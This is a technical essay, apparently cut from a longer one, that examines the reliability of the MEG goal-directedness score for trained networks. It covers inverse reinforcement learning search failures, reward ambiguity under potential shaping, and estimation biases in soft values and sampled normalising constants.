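| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The other experiment made the policy take a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step:

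| $\varepsilon$ | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Unlike the known-utility scores, which are deterministic, the unknown-utility scores depend on the reward network's random initial weights, so MacDermott and colleagues report the mean of several runs. They don't state how many runs they averaged, or whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors.

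The tables mostly match the paper's summary that known-utility MEG falls as the goal gets easier, although MEG rises slightly from length 3 to length 4. A more serious problem is in the first row, where the known-utility score for the one-square goal is 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the best reward in its class must score at least that much, but the estimate is 34.3.

### Why the estimate is too low

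The network can almost certainly represent the true reward. One can project the 40 squares onto a line so that no two land on the same point, then fit a piecewise linear function through their 40 rewards. A network with one hidden layer of about 40 ReLUs can represent any such function, and this one had 256. Unless something else restricted the network's output, training failed to find a reward as good as the true one even though the network could represent it.

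A local maximum could be the cause. The spread for this goal, ±2.6, is more than four times the spread for any other goal, as one would expect if some runs ended at worse solutions.

Training may also have stopped too soon, because the best $\beta$ for an optimal policy is infinite and the search can only approach the maximum. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, gradient ascent on $\beta$ with a step size of 1 is still about $1/(4t)$ nats below the maximum after $t$ updates, so cutting the gap by 90% takes ten times as many updates. CliffWorld has many more decisions, and some of the alternatives may be nearly as good as the best move, which would slow the search further.

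The gap of 3.5 nats is small enough for this to be plausible. With four moves to choose from, each step contributes at most $\log4\approx1.39$ nats to the score, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 steps. The gap is then at most 0.125 nats per step, which means the learned reward's predictions gave the policy's actions, on geometric average, at least 88% of the probability that the true reward's predictions did.

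MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm from imitation, an open-source library of imitation learning methods. For the library's small-environment algorithm, the default target is a mismatch of at most 0.001 between the two policies' visits to any state, or a gradient norm of at most 0.0001. In a tutorial run in the documentation, with 40-step episodes, the mismatch was still 12.9 and the gradient norm 1.42 at the last logged iteration, number 750. That run apparently used a linear reward, so it could not have been stuck in a local maximum. The neural network example in the documentation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* has one hidden layer of 256 units, as in the MEG paper, though the other settings may have differed.

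Stopping early seems the more likely explanation, since such a wide network has a lot of freedom to fit only 40 numbers. Anyone with the released code could easily check by training for ten times as long and seeing whether the score keeps rising. They could also replace the network with a table of 40 numbers, which makes the problem concave, or start the network at the true reward and see whether it stays there.

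Averaging the runs also makes the estimate lower than it needs to be. With exact soft values, every run gives a valid lower bound, so the highest is the best estimate. For the same reason, the best available lower bound for the one-square goal is the known-utility score of 37.8.

The other twelve rows pass the check, but this is weak evidence that the search went well. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the known-utility score is only 2.4, so a search that found a reward scoring 5 would also have passed.

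### Random mistakes and costly mistakes

The known-utility score falls from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 when 10% of the actions are random, while the unknown-utility score falls only from 34.3 to 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues say the decline is predictable because the policies get less optimal, but that doesn't explain why the true reward predicts so much worse than the learned one after this change. One interpretation is that the soft-optimal model doesn't fit random errors well.

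A soft-optimal agent makes mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. A policy that picks a random action 10% of the time makes both equally often. Suppose a mouse makes two separate decisions with two options each. The first gives a reward of +10 or −10, and the second gives +1 or −1. The mouse picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the better option, so it chooses correctly 95% of the time in each decision, and its expected total reward is 9.9.

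The soft-optimal policy with the same expected reward as the mouse has $\beta\approx0.21$. It is right 98% of the time on the important decision but only 60% on the other. This underestimates the mouse's reliability on the second decision, so the score is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.39 for a perfect mouse. A learned reward can make the two decisions equally important. The soft-optimal policy is then right 95% of the time on both, and the score is 0.99 nats.

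The difference grows as the important decision matters more relative to the small ones. If there are nine small decisions and the important one matters a thousand times more, the perfect mouse scores 6.9, the learned reward 4.9 and the true reward 0.5. The proportions are close to those in CliffWorld, where a stray step near the edge is much worse than one elsewhere.

The scores at high $\varepsilon$ are also consistent with this reading. A known-utility score depends only on the policy's expected reward, and it is zero when that reward equals a uniformly random policy's. As $\varepsilon$ falls, the score goes from 0.008 at $\varepsilon=0.9$ to 0.001 at 0.8, and doesn't start rising steadily until 0.7. If these tiny values are accurate, the expected reward first moves away from the random policy's and then back towards it. A mostly random agent with a slight tendency to walk past a cliff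 probably does worse than a uniformly random one.

The policy's added randomness could by itself account for the learned reward's drop at $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the random action is one of four, the policy takes its preferred action 92.5% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would score only 1.04 nats per step instead of 1.39. Scaling 34.3 down in that proportion gives 25.7, close to the observed 26.1. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the same calculation gives 7.7, but the learned reward scored only 2.9. Perhaps no state-only reward does better, because a wandering agent visits many more squares and the reward has to predict its preferred move in each of them, or perhaps the search missed a better one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

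Anyone scoring a trained network should turn off any random exploration left over from training. Otherwise, the score for the training reward could be close to zero even if the network pursues that reward almost all the time.

### Adversarial training

AIRL has the added difficulty that the best discriminator changes every time the imitator improves, so a reward that suits one imitator may be wrong for the next. Fu and colleagues' remedy is to train on samples from the last 20 iterations, and *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to every IRL method it compared.

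Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of how sensitive these methods are to their settings. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten continuous-control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. They drew the settings at random, removed the clearly bad ones, and repeated the process.

Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could help or harm greatly, and the best method depended on the task. The discriminator's best learning rate was $10^{-6}$, at least a hundred times lower than the agent's, when it was trained with no regularisation (limits on how closely it can fit its data) or with some types of it. With other types, the discriminator's learning rate hardly mattered. Orsini and colleagues therefore warn that changing one setting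 while holding the others fixed can lead to wrong conclusions.

They also tested the $\log\mu(a\mid s)$ term that gives AIRL's discriminator its special form. Including it significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC, which reuses old data. This is a problem for the scoring procedure, which relies on that form to recover a reward. Learning the reward with PPO and only then switching to SAC, as Zhang, Zhou and Zhou advise, would avoid the problem.

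Some of the results are encouraging. After tuning, one group of settings worked well across the tasks, though the learning rate and rescaling still needed adjusting. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed no explicit regularisation. Discriminators that saw only states did almost as well as those that also saw actions. AIRL's reward formula worked best on demonstrations from trained agents, which are what a scorer would have, while a different formula worked better on human demonstrations.

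Newer results are less favourable to AIRL. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, compared several methods on four simulated bodies, using one demonstration for each. They left AIRL out of the table because it consistently did badly despite extensive tuning. On Ant, GAIL, a related adversarial method that doesn't recover a reward, averaged 1,108 with a spread of ±532 over three random seeds. Their maximum-likelihood method averaged 4,920 ± 12, and the demonstrator averaged 5,926. On Half-Cheetah, however, GAIL varied less than maximum likelihood, with a spread of ±87 compared with ±250.

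Three seeds and one demonstration are weak evidence, especially when researchers are comparing rival methods with their own. Zeng and colleagues had also dropped AIRL from their main comparison in 2022, but several people worked on both papers, so the two results aren't fully independent. *GRACE* got respectable returns from AIRL with 200 demonstrations, and anyone who can run the network being scored can generate as many as they want. Still, failures like these matter more for MEG than for imitation because they are harder to notice. Someone training a robot to walk can see it fall and try again, but someone who gets a low score for an unfamiliar network may believe it.

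A scorer can tune the settings without knowing the true reward by choosing the settings that give the best predictions on a separate set of recorded runs. But they have to put the same effort into tuning for every network they compare. If one network gets fifty attempts and another gets five, the first may look more goal-directed only because the scorer tried more settings for it.

### Convergence guarantees

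Maximum-likelihood IRL avoids the adversarial game and has convergence proofs. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the policy must adapt faster than the reward changes to stay close to soft-optimal for the current reward. They prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over $K$ rounds, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

The proof requires three things:

- Under any policy, the environment settles quickly into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started. A game with irreversible moves violates this.
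- The reward's gradient with respect to its parameters is bounded and changes smoothly. A network of ReLUs violates the smoothness condition, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.
- The soft values are exact. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues estimated them with SAC.

Even when all three conditions hold, the gradient is only guaranteed to go to zero. It is also zero in the case of the dead unit that gives a perfect mouse a score of 0. The result is guaranteed to be a global maximum only if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

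Their experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. With a state-only reward and one demonstration, their method reached 79% to 101% of the demonstrator's return on five simulated bodies, including 88% on Half-Cheetah. AIRL with a state-only reward reached 49% on Half-Cheetah in Fu and colleagues' experiments, although the demonstrators and training methods were different.

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to neural rewards by proving that their algorithm approaches the global maximum for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, as the number of units $m$ goes to infinity. The weights of a very wide network barely have to move from their random starting values to fit the data. Over such short distances the network's output is nearly linear in its weights, so the problem becomes nearly concave again. The departure from concavity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

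They also let a second network estimate the soft values, which therefore no longer have to be exact. To do this, they make further assumptions about the policies and the distribution of states, and they train only the first layer of each network. One of the error terms shrinks as $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of units, so going from 256 units to 4,096 only halves it. The number of training steps grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes up to 256 times as many steps. The theory requires infinitely wide networks, which they name as a limitation, while the networks in their experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units.

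The theorem guarantees a nearly maximal log-probability for the recorded actions, which is what MEG depends on. But it assumes that rewards are bounded, and a deterministic policy's best score may be reachable only with an infinitely large reward. The search for the best $\beta$ after training can compensate by scaling the reward further.

Overall, the theory is a reason to prefer maximum likelihood and wide reward networks. It doesn't show that any particular training run has succeeded.

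### Testing the search on known rewards

Researchers can test whether training finds the best-fitting reward by running the search on policies whose scores are already known. They could choose a reward and a value of $\beta$, then compute the soft-optimal policy $\pi$. If the class contains the reward, the unknown-utility score is exactly $n\log|A|-H(\pi)$, the most that any predictor could achieve. They would then hide the reward, run the whole search from recorded behaviour, and check how close its score comes to this value.

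In a large environment, the trained policy will only be roughly soft-optimal, but two limits still apply. The formula gives a ceiling, which can be estimated by averaging the policy's log-probabilities for its own actions. The score for the training reward gives a floor, as long as the class contains that reward. An estimate below the floor means the search failed, as it did for CliffWorld's one-square goal. The ceiling helps where the floor is too low to be useful, as with the policies that made random errors.

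Each policy also needs many restarts from different random weights. If one run in five finds the best reward, ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. Researchers should publish every result, because if the best score keeps rising as they add runs, the search isn't finished. They can't detect a fault that all the runs share, such as stopping too early, by restarting, so the floor and the ceiling are still necessary.

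The test policies should share the environment and architecture of the networks to be scored, and should cover a variety of rewards, including some that are hard to learn. If the estimates came within a few per cent of the ceiling for twenty such policies, a low score for a new network in that environment would be real evidence that no reward in the class predicts it well. When a network's training reward is available, checking the floor takes only one extra known-utility calculation, so there is little reason to skip it.

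## Whether an ambiguous reward makes the score ambiguous

Many rewards fit a policy equally well, and even a perfect search returns only one of them. MEG does not depend on which one training finds, because rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy give exactly the same score. Their predictions can still differ when the environment changes.

### Two rewards for one policy

Fu and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with three states, which one can picture as a junction and two rooms. At the junction, a mouse presses button a to enter room A or button b to enter room B. From either room it can only go back to the junction. Here are two possible rewards:

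| | State reward | Action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a at the junction | 0 | +1 |
| Pressing b at the junction | 0 | −1 |
| Leaving room A | +1 | 0 |
| Leaving room B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through room A is worth +1 and one through room B is worth −1. Without discounting, and with $\beta=\log2$, the soft-optimal mouse chooses room A 80% of the time in either case. A real mouse that does the same scores 0.19 nats per round trip for both rewards. (The way back adds nothing, because there is only one action.)

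The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, the kind of term that $h$ absorbs in AIRL. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state $s$ and adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here the potential is 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 at the junction. The reward for pressing a becomes $0+1-0=1$, and the reward for leaving room A becomes $1+0-1=0$.

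Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The mouse doesn't choose where it starts, so in MEG's fixed-length runs, shaping doesn't change the policy if the potential is the same at every possible end point.

### What behaviour determines

Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in a given environment when the reward depends on the state and action. This follows from the theorem by Cao and colleagues that, with discounting, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal for any given choice of soft values $v$. That reward is

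$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

In a 40-square grid, this leaves one free number per square. Subtracting the formula for one choice of $v$ from the formula for another cancels the policy term and leaves only a shaping term.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, it is ambiguous in one more way. A reward of 1 for pulling a lever is equivalent to a reward of 2 if a fair coin then lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, because the expected reward is the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change *S′-redistribution*. The term also covers any change to the reward for transitions that can't happen.

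### Why the score is still definite

MEG uses a reward only to generate a family of soft-optimal policies, one for each $\beta$. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the soft value of every action in state $s$. This doesn't change the differences between the actions' values, so the policy stays the same for every $\beta$. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore generate the same family, and any policy gets the same score for both.

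Skalse and colleagues' paper gives a general rule that covers this case. If a change to the reward doesn't affect some object, it doesn't affect anything that can be computed from that object either. They add that ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the application. For MEG that result is the score, so an observer can know how goal-directed a policy is without knowing which of the equivalent rewards is the real one.

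The rewards must share a soft-optimal policy, not just an optimal one. The mouse from earlier, which makes two decisions and picks at random 10% of the time, scores 0.64 nats if one decision is worth ten times as much as the other and 0.99 nats if they are worth the same, even though the same choices are best in both cases.

Rewards can also tie for the highest score without being equivalent. Suppose a mouse makes two separate decisions and is right 80% of the time on each. If the class contains only a reward for the first decision and a reward for the second, both score 0.19. The maximum score is unambiguous, but the two rewards lead to different predictions about what the mouse will do, even in the environment where it was scored.

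### Restricted classes and unvisited states

The argument is weaker for a restricted class of reward functions, which may not contain any of the equivalent rewards. Suppose a robot on a line makes two moves, each to the right with 80% probability. A reward for every move to the right is equivalent to a reward proportional to the final position. Both predict the robot's behavior exactly and give a goal-directedness score of 0.39 nats.

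Now suppose a researcher allows only rewards proportional to the current position, given after every move. The first move affects both positions and so counts twice, which means the predicted probabilities must be more extreme for the first move than for the second. The best prediction gives a move to the right a probability of 0.85 on the first move and 0.70 on the second, for a score of 0.35. All of these rewards are simple functions of position, and the robot's behaviour doesn't show which kind to allow. Each class of rewards gives a definite score, but a researcher who tries only one class may underestimate how goal-directed the robot is.

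The reward is also ambiguous in states that the policy never visits. If a mouse always goes to room A, its behaviour is consistent with a reward of −1 or −100 for room B, and the score is 0.69 either way. But a reward of +50 for room B would send the predicting policy there and make the prediction badly wrong, so training would push that reward down.

The mouse's behavior constrains the reward less in places further from its usual path. If room B had two exits, one to a garden and one to a cellar, no recording of this mouse would show which it preferred. Any preference that left room B unattractive overall would give the same score. If someone put the mouse in room B and used the learned reward to predict which exit it would take, the prediction would come from the network's initial weights and not from the mouse's behavior.

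### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Restricting the reward to states removes some of the ambiguity. For example, it rules out the action reward for the junction. Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if training reaches the optimum, the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a state-only reward, the environment is deterministic, and all the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

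The junction example does not meet this last condition. Rooms A and B are linked because the junction leads to both, but no state leads to both the junction and a room. One can therefore add 5 to the state reward at the junction and subtract 5 in both rooms, giving rewards of 5, −4 and −6. Every round trip includes the junction and one room once each, so the totals are still +1 and −1.

This ambiguity would matter if someone added a button for staying at the junction. The mouse would then do best under the original state reward by going back and forth between the junction and room A, for an average of 0.5 per step, but under the altered reward by staying put, for 5 per step. If the button had been there during training, it would have linked all three states and ruled out the altered reward.

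Cao and colleagues point out that links alone aren't enough. If the only action can lead to every state, all the states are linked, but we can't learn anything about the reward from the behaviour. They prove that linking is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic, or when every state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

They also give the equations that a policy must satisfy for any state-only reward to fit it exactly. Most trained networks probably don't satisfy these equations, so they have no true reward for the recovery theorem to recover. MEG can still score these networks because it doesn't need an exact fit.

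### The random matrix argument

Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis is behind the advice to combine PPO with SAC, claim that recovery is nearly automatic in large environments. They replace the linking condition with one on the matrix $P$, whose entries are the transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. The new condition is that the rank of $P-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, is one less than the number of states. They argue that AIRL then recovers a state-only reward up to a constant, as the discount factor approaches 1.

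$P$ is unknown for a large environment, so the analysis treats it as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all probability distributions. As the number of states $|S|$ goes to infinity, one singular value of $P-I$ is zero and the others are within order $|S|^{-1/4}$ of 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree. The result also holds with a few obstacles, though the singular values move further from 1 as barriers get wider.

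The junction is a counterexample to the first part of this argument. For the mouse that chooses room A 80% of the time,

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.8&0.2\\1&-1&0\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows are the junction, room A and room B. The rank is 2, as the condition requires, yet rewards of 0, +1 and −1 produce the same behaviour as 5, −4 and −6. The error seems to be in a step of the proof that solves a system of equations with zero on the right-hand side. What belongs there is the difference between the recovered reward and the true one, so the step assumes roughly what the proof sets out to show.

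The random model is also unrealistic because it lets almost any state follow any other, whereas a robot's next position is always close to its last one. Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiments are still evidence that AIRL's rewards can work when the maze or body changes, but the matrix theory doesn't explain why.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose someone swaps the wiring at the junction, so that button a leads to room B and button b to room A. A mouse that wants to be in room A, and knows about the swap, now presses b 80% of the time. With $\beta$ kept at $\log2$, the two rewards predict its choices very differently (in nats per round trip, relative to guessing):

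| | Original wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| State reward | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Action reward | 0.19 | −0.64 |

$\beta$ should stay fixed after the change, because refitting it would hide the failed prediction. With $\beta=-\log2$, the action reward would also score 0.19 under the new wiring, as a reward that the mouse reliably avoids.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish the rewards. If the mouse values a reward half as much when it comes one step later, the soft-optimal probability of choosing room A falls to 67% under the state reward, which arrives when the mouse leaves the room. The probability stays at 80% under the action reward, which arrives immediately.

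Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments or discount factors differ enough. They differ enough if no shaping in the first case changes the reward in the same way as a shaping in the second, except for shapings that only add a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar condition. Swapping the wiring isn't enough, because the reward of 5, −4 and −6 fits the mouse's behavior under both wirings. Even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike.

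A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time, a soft-optimal policy's behaviour near the end of a run shows how much of an action's value came from later rewards. For example, if room B led to room A instead of back to the junction, round trips would take two or three steps, and Cao and colleagues' results imply that seven steps would be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, given any reward paid at the end. At the original junction, where every round trip takes two steps, no number of steps is enough. A deadline also doesn't help if the network receives neither the step number nor anything that reveals it.

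These theorems also assume that the policy is soft-optimal for the same reward in both environments. A frozen network doesn't retrain when someone changes the wiring, so it may keep pressing *a* out of habit or because nothing in its input reveals the swap. Data from a second environment is still useful, but there may be no single reward that fits the network's behavior in both.

### Using the score in other environments

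Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting models. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern that fits past decisions can fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a high MEG shows that some reward predicts the network's actions in the situations measured, but rewards that are equivalent there may predict different actions elsewhere.

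MacDermott and colleagues also note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they take different actions in the starting state. Suppose two networks differ only at a fork where they start, with the first always turning left and the second always turning right. In the left-hand maze, both would take the only optimal route to a goal, which has ten moves with four available actions at each. In the right-hand maze, both would move at random. The first network can then score $\log2+10\log4\approx14.6$ nats and the second only 0.69.

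Neither number is wrong, since the second network's behaviour contains almost no evidence of a goal. But anyone who takes 0.69 to describe the network in general will be surprised when it starts in the left-hand maze. Starting half of the runs in each maze would give both networks about 6.9 nats. This is a fairer comparison, but the researcher has to choose the mixture of starting points and should report it with the score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals, which predict behaviour across such changes, from spurious goals, which only correlate with the true ones in training. They leave this to future work.

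Knowing the reward still might not be enough to predict an agent, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in how likely an outcome is under each, according to the agent's internal model of the world. The gap lies between −1 and 1. The paper proves that, for one kind of change to the environment, internal models that produce the same observed behaviour can have a gap of either −1 or 1 after the change. Past behaviour then doesn't even show which decision the agent would favour.

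MEG doesn't account for an agent's mistaken beliefs about its environment, because soft value iteration uses the actual transition probabilities. If a mouse keeps pressing button a after the swap, the action reward predicts its behavior well and the state reward predicts it badly. The mouse may like button a, or it may want room A and not have noticed that the wiring changed.

### Language models

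The ambiguity is especially large when the state is all the text so far, as in Rafailov and colleagues' analysis of language models. Each text can then be reached from only one other, the same text without its last token. One can therefore add 3 to the reward for having written "I am" and subtract 3 from the reward for every token that could come next, including the one that ends the text, without changing the model's probabilities. The same adjustment works for every unfinished text, so a recovered reward for individual tokens is largely arbitrary.

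Total rewards for complete answers are much better determined. Adding a token has a certain result, so for a soft-optimal model the terms $\beta\,(Q-V)$ add up exactly over an answer:

$$\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\beta\,\big(R(\text{answer})-V(\text{prompt})\big)$$

When $\beta$ is positive, any reward that fits the model exactly therefore ranks the answers to a prompt by their probability under the model.

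A natural test of IRL on a fine-tuned language model is to take pairs of answers and count how often the recovered reward prefers the same one as the reward used in fine-tuning. But a researcher could also rank the pairs by the model's own probabilities, without running IRL. High agreement is therefore evidence for the recovered reward only to the extent that it beats this baseline, or matches it with a reward that depends on much less than the full text. Even perfect accuracy on complete answers wouldn't show that the rewards for individual tokens were right, or that the model would pursue the same reward on unfamiliar prompts.

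### A direct test

An experiment on a single network could show how much the ambiguity matters in practice:

1. Learn about ten rewards from the same recordings, with different initial weights and at least two reward classes. Keep those whose scores on new runs are within, say, 1% of the best.
2. Compare the probabilities that the remaining rewards predict in the original environment, to see whether they are equivalent or merely tied.
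3. Change the environment in several ways, for instance by moving a wall, swapping two buttons or starting runs away from the usual paths. Record the frozen network in each version.
4. Train a new soft-optimal policy on each reward in each version, with $\beta$ fixed at its original value, and measure how well it predicts the recorded actions.

With five rewards and four changed environments, step 4 takes 20 training runs. Fu and colleagues' transfer experiments are close to this step, but they measured how much true reward the new policies earned rather than whether those policies predicted the original network's behavior in the changed environment.

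If the rewards' predictions agree in the original environment but diverge in the others, the score is a sound description of the network there, in the original environment, but none of the rewards can be relied on to predict its behavior elsewhere. If all the rewards keep predicting well, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, and the learned rewards have probably captured something the network pursues. If they all fail, that suggests the network was following habits that happened to look like a goal, or acting on outdated information about its environment. Running the network's training reward through step 4 as well would help to interpret a failure. If the training reward still predicts the network's behavior when the learned rewards don't, the problem is with the learned rewards, not the network.

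## Whether estimation error is smaller than the score

Ambiguity in the reward leaves the score unchanged only if the soft values are exact. In a large environment, a neural network has to estimate them, so MacDermott and colleagues call the result an approximate lower bound. Estimation errors can raise or lower the score, so a policy with no goal could look goal-directed.

### How far errors can move the score

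For a soft-optimal policy, the log-probability of an action is

$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\beta\,Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)$$

Suppose every estimate of $\beta Q$ is within $d$ of the true value. Then each exponential in the sum is off by a factor between $e^{-d}$ and $e^{d}$, and so is the whole sum. Its logarithm is therefore off by at most $d$. The first term can also be off by up to $d$, so the log-probability is off by at most $2d$.

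With $d=0.1$, the error over 1,000 decisions could reach 200 nats. A policy as goal-directed as the 80% mouse scores 0.193 nats per decision, or 193 nats in total, so one couldn't use this bound alone to distinguish it from a policy that scores zero.

The bound is a worst case. A real measurement comes close to it only if the errors happen to favour the actions that the studied policy takes. For example, suppose a network plays a game with 18 buttons and presses an arbitrary but fixed button in each state. No reward in the class helps to predict it, so its true score is zero. If the estimates of $\beta Q$ are 0.1 too high for the button it presses and 0.1 too low for the other 17, the score rises by

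$$0.1-\log\frac{e^{0.1}+17\,e^{-0.1}}{18}\approx0.19$$

per decision, or 188 nats over 1,000 decisions.

Errors unrelated to the studied policy lower the score on average, because a noisy forecast is slightly worse than an exact one. For the 80% mouse, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 lower the score by about 0.0016 nats per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, they would typically lower it by about 1.6 nats, although errors of the same size could in principle raise it by 200.

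The errors may well be related to the studied policy. If the predicting policy has the same architecture and training algorithm as the studied network, both may fail to respond to the same distant objects. The predictor then scores higher because of a shared failure that no reward explains. Testing on new runs doesn't remove this error, since both networks will fail to respond to the same objects there too.

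### Why the imitator can't do the scoring

AIRL already produces a policy that resembles the studied one. Reusing this imitator would avoid training new policies, but it could give high scores to policies without goals, because a perfect copy of any policy reaches the ceiling of $n\log|A|-H(\pi)$. A perfect copy of the network with the arbitrary buttons would score $1{,}000\log18\approx2{,}890$ nats. Ordinary supervised learning on the recorded actions would produce the same copy without AIRL.

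A score is guaranteed to be a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG only if the predicting policy is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. Other policies can score higher than the true MEG.

Training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward prevents copying, because the recordings affect the policy only through the reward and $\beta$. But it doesn't make the new policy exactly soft-optimal.

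In one case, inexact values still give an exactly soft-optimal policy. Suppose the reward can be any function of the state, plus a final payment that depends on where the run ends. A network $W(s)$ estimates $\beta$ times the soft value of each state, and the scorer predicts actions with

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[W(s')\mid s,a]\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[W(s')\mid s,a']\big)}$$

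However inaccurate $W$ is, this policy is soft-optimal, with $\beta=1$, for the reward

$$r'(s)=W(s)-\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[W(s')\mid s,a]\big)$$

and a final payment of $W$ at the last state. To check this, add $r'(s)$ to the logarithm of the sum. The result is $W(s)$, as the soft value recursion requires.

For the two-move mouse, the correct $W$ is 0.92 after a good first move and 0 after a bad one. If the network estimates 1.1 and 0, the predicted probability of a good first move rises from 0.71 to 0.75. This is exactly the probability for a mouse that gets an extra reward of 0.18 for being in the right place halfway, so the error has the same effect as adding that reward.

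This method needs a finite number of actions and a simulator that can try each one from every recorded state. If the environment is random, it also needs enough samples of the next state to average over. The main limitation is that $r'$ can depend on the whole state, so the bound is not valid for narrower classes of reward, such as those that depend only on a player's position. This matters because using a narrower class is one of the main ways to guard against a trivial fit.

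### Competent policies

If the estimates of $Q$ are off by up to $e$ in units of reward, then $d=\beta e$, so the possible error grows in proportion to $\beta$. The best $\beta$ is higher for more competent policies. For a mouse that makes one move for a reward of +1 or −1, the best $\beta$ is 0.69 at 80% reliability, 2.3 at 99% and 3.5 at 99.9%. With $e=0.1$, the bound on the error is 0.14, 0.46 and 0.69 nats respectively, while the score cannot exceed $\log2\approx0.69$ nats.

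An error of this size does little harm when the mouse is choosing whether to get the cheese. At 99.9% reliability, the two values of $\beta Q$ are 6.9 apart, so the prediction is almost certain with or without the error. The error does more harm when the options have similar values. Suppose the same mouse also chooses between two routes whose values differ by 0.05. A soft-optimal mouse with $\beta=3.45$ takes the better route 54% of the time, but if each value is off by up to 0.1, the prediction could be anywhere from 37% to 70%. A long task may include many decisions like this one.

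For an optimal policy, the best $\beta$ is infinite. At that value, even a tiny estimation error can make the predictor give probability zero to an action the policy takes, which makes the log-probability minus infinity. The search over $\beta$ therefore returns a finite value, which keeps that probability above zero, and the score comes out too low.

Errors also accumulate, because the recursion computes each soft value from later ones. If each step adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$ to $\beta$ times the soft value, the total can reach $n\varepsilon$ after $n$ steps. Guaranteeing $d=0.1$ at the start of a 1,000-step run would require an error of at most 0.0001 per step.

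### Sampled normalising constants

With 18 buttons, the sum over actions is easy to compute. With continuous actions it becomes an integral, $Z(s)=\int\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))\,da$, called the normalising constant. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) describes it as "generally intractable". The usual solution is to draw $M$ actions from a known density $q$ and average their weights:

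$$\hat Z=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a_i)\big)}{q(a_i\mid s)}$$

$\hat Z$ is correct on average, but its logarithm is not. Logarithms curve downwards, so an underestimate of $Z$ lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Expanding to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\approx\log Z-\frac{v}{2M}$$

where $v$ is the relative variance of the weights, meaning their variance divided by the square of their mean. Since the log-probability of an action subtracts $\log\hat Z$, the score is too high by about $v/2M$ per decision.

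With 50 samples and a relative variance of 10, the bias is about 0.1 nats per decision. Over 1,000 decisions it adds about 100 nats, more than half of what the 80% mouse would score. The bias raises every policy's score, whether or not the errors resemble that policy's habits, because the estimated probabilities add up to more than one on average.

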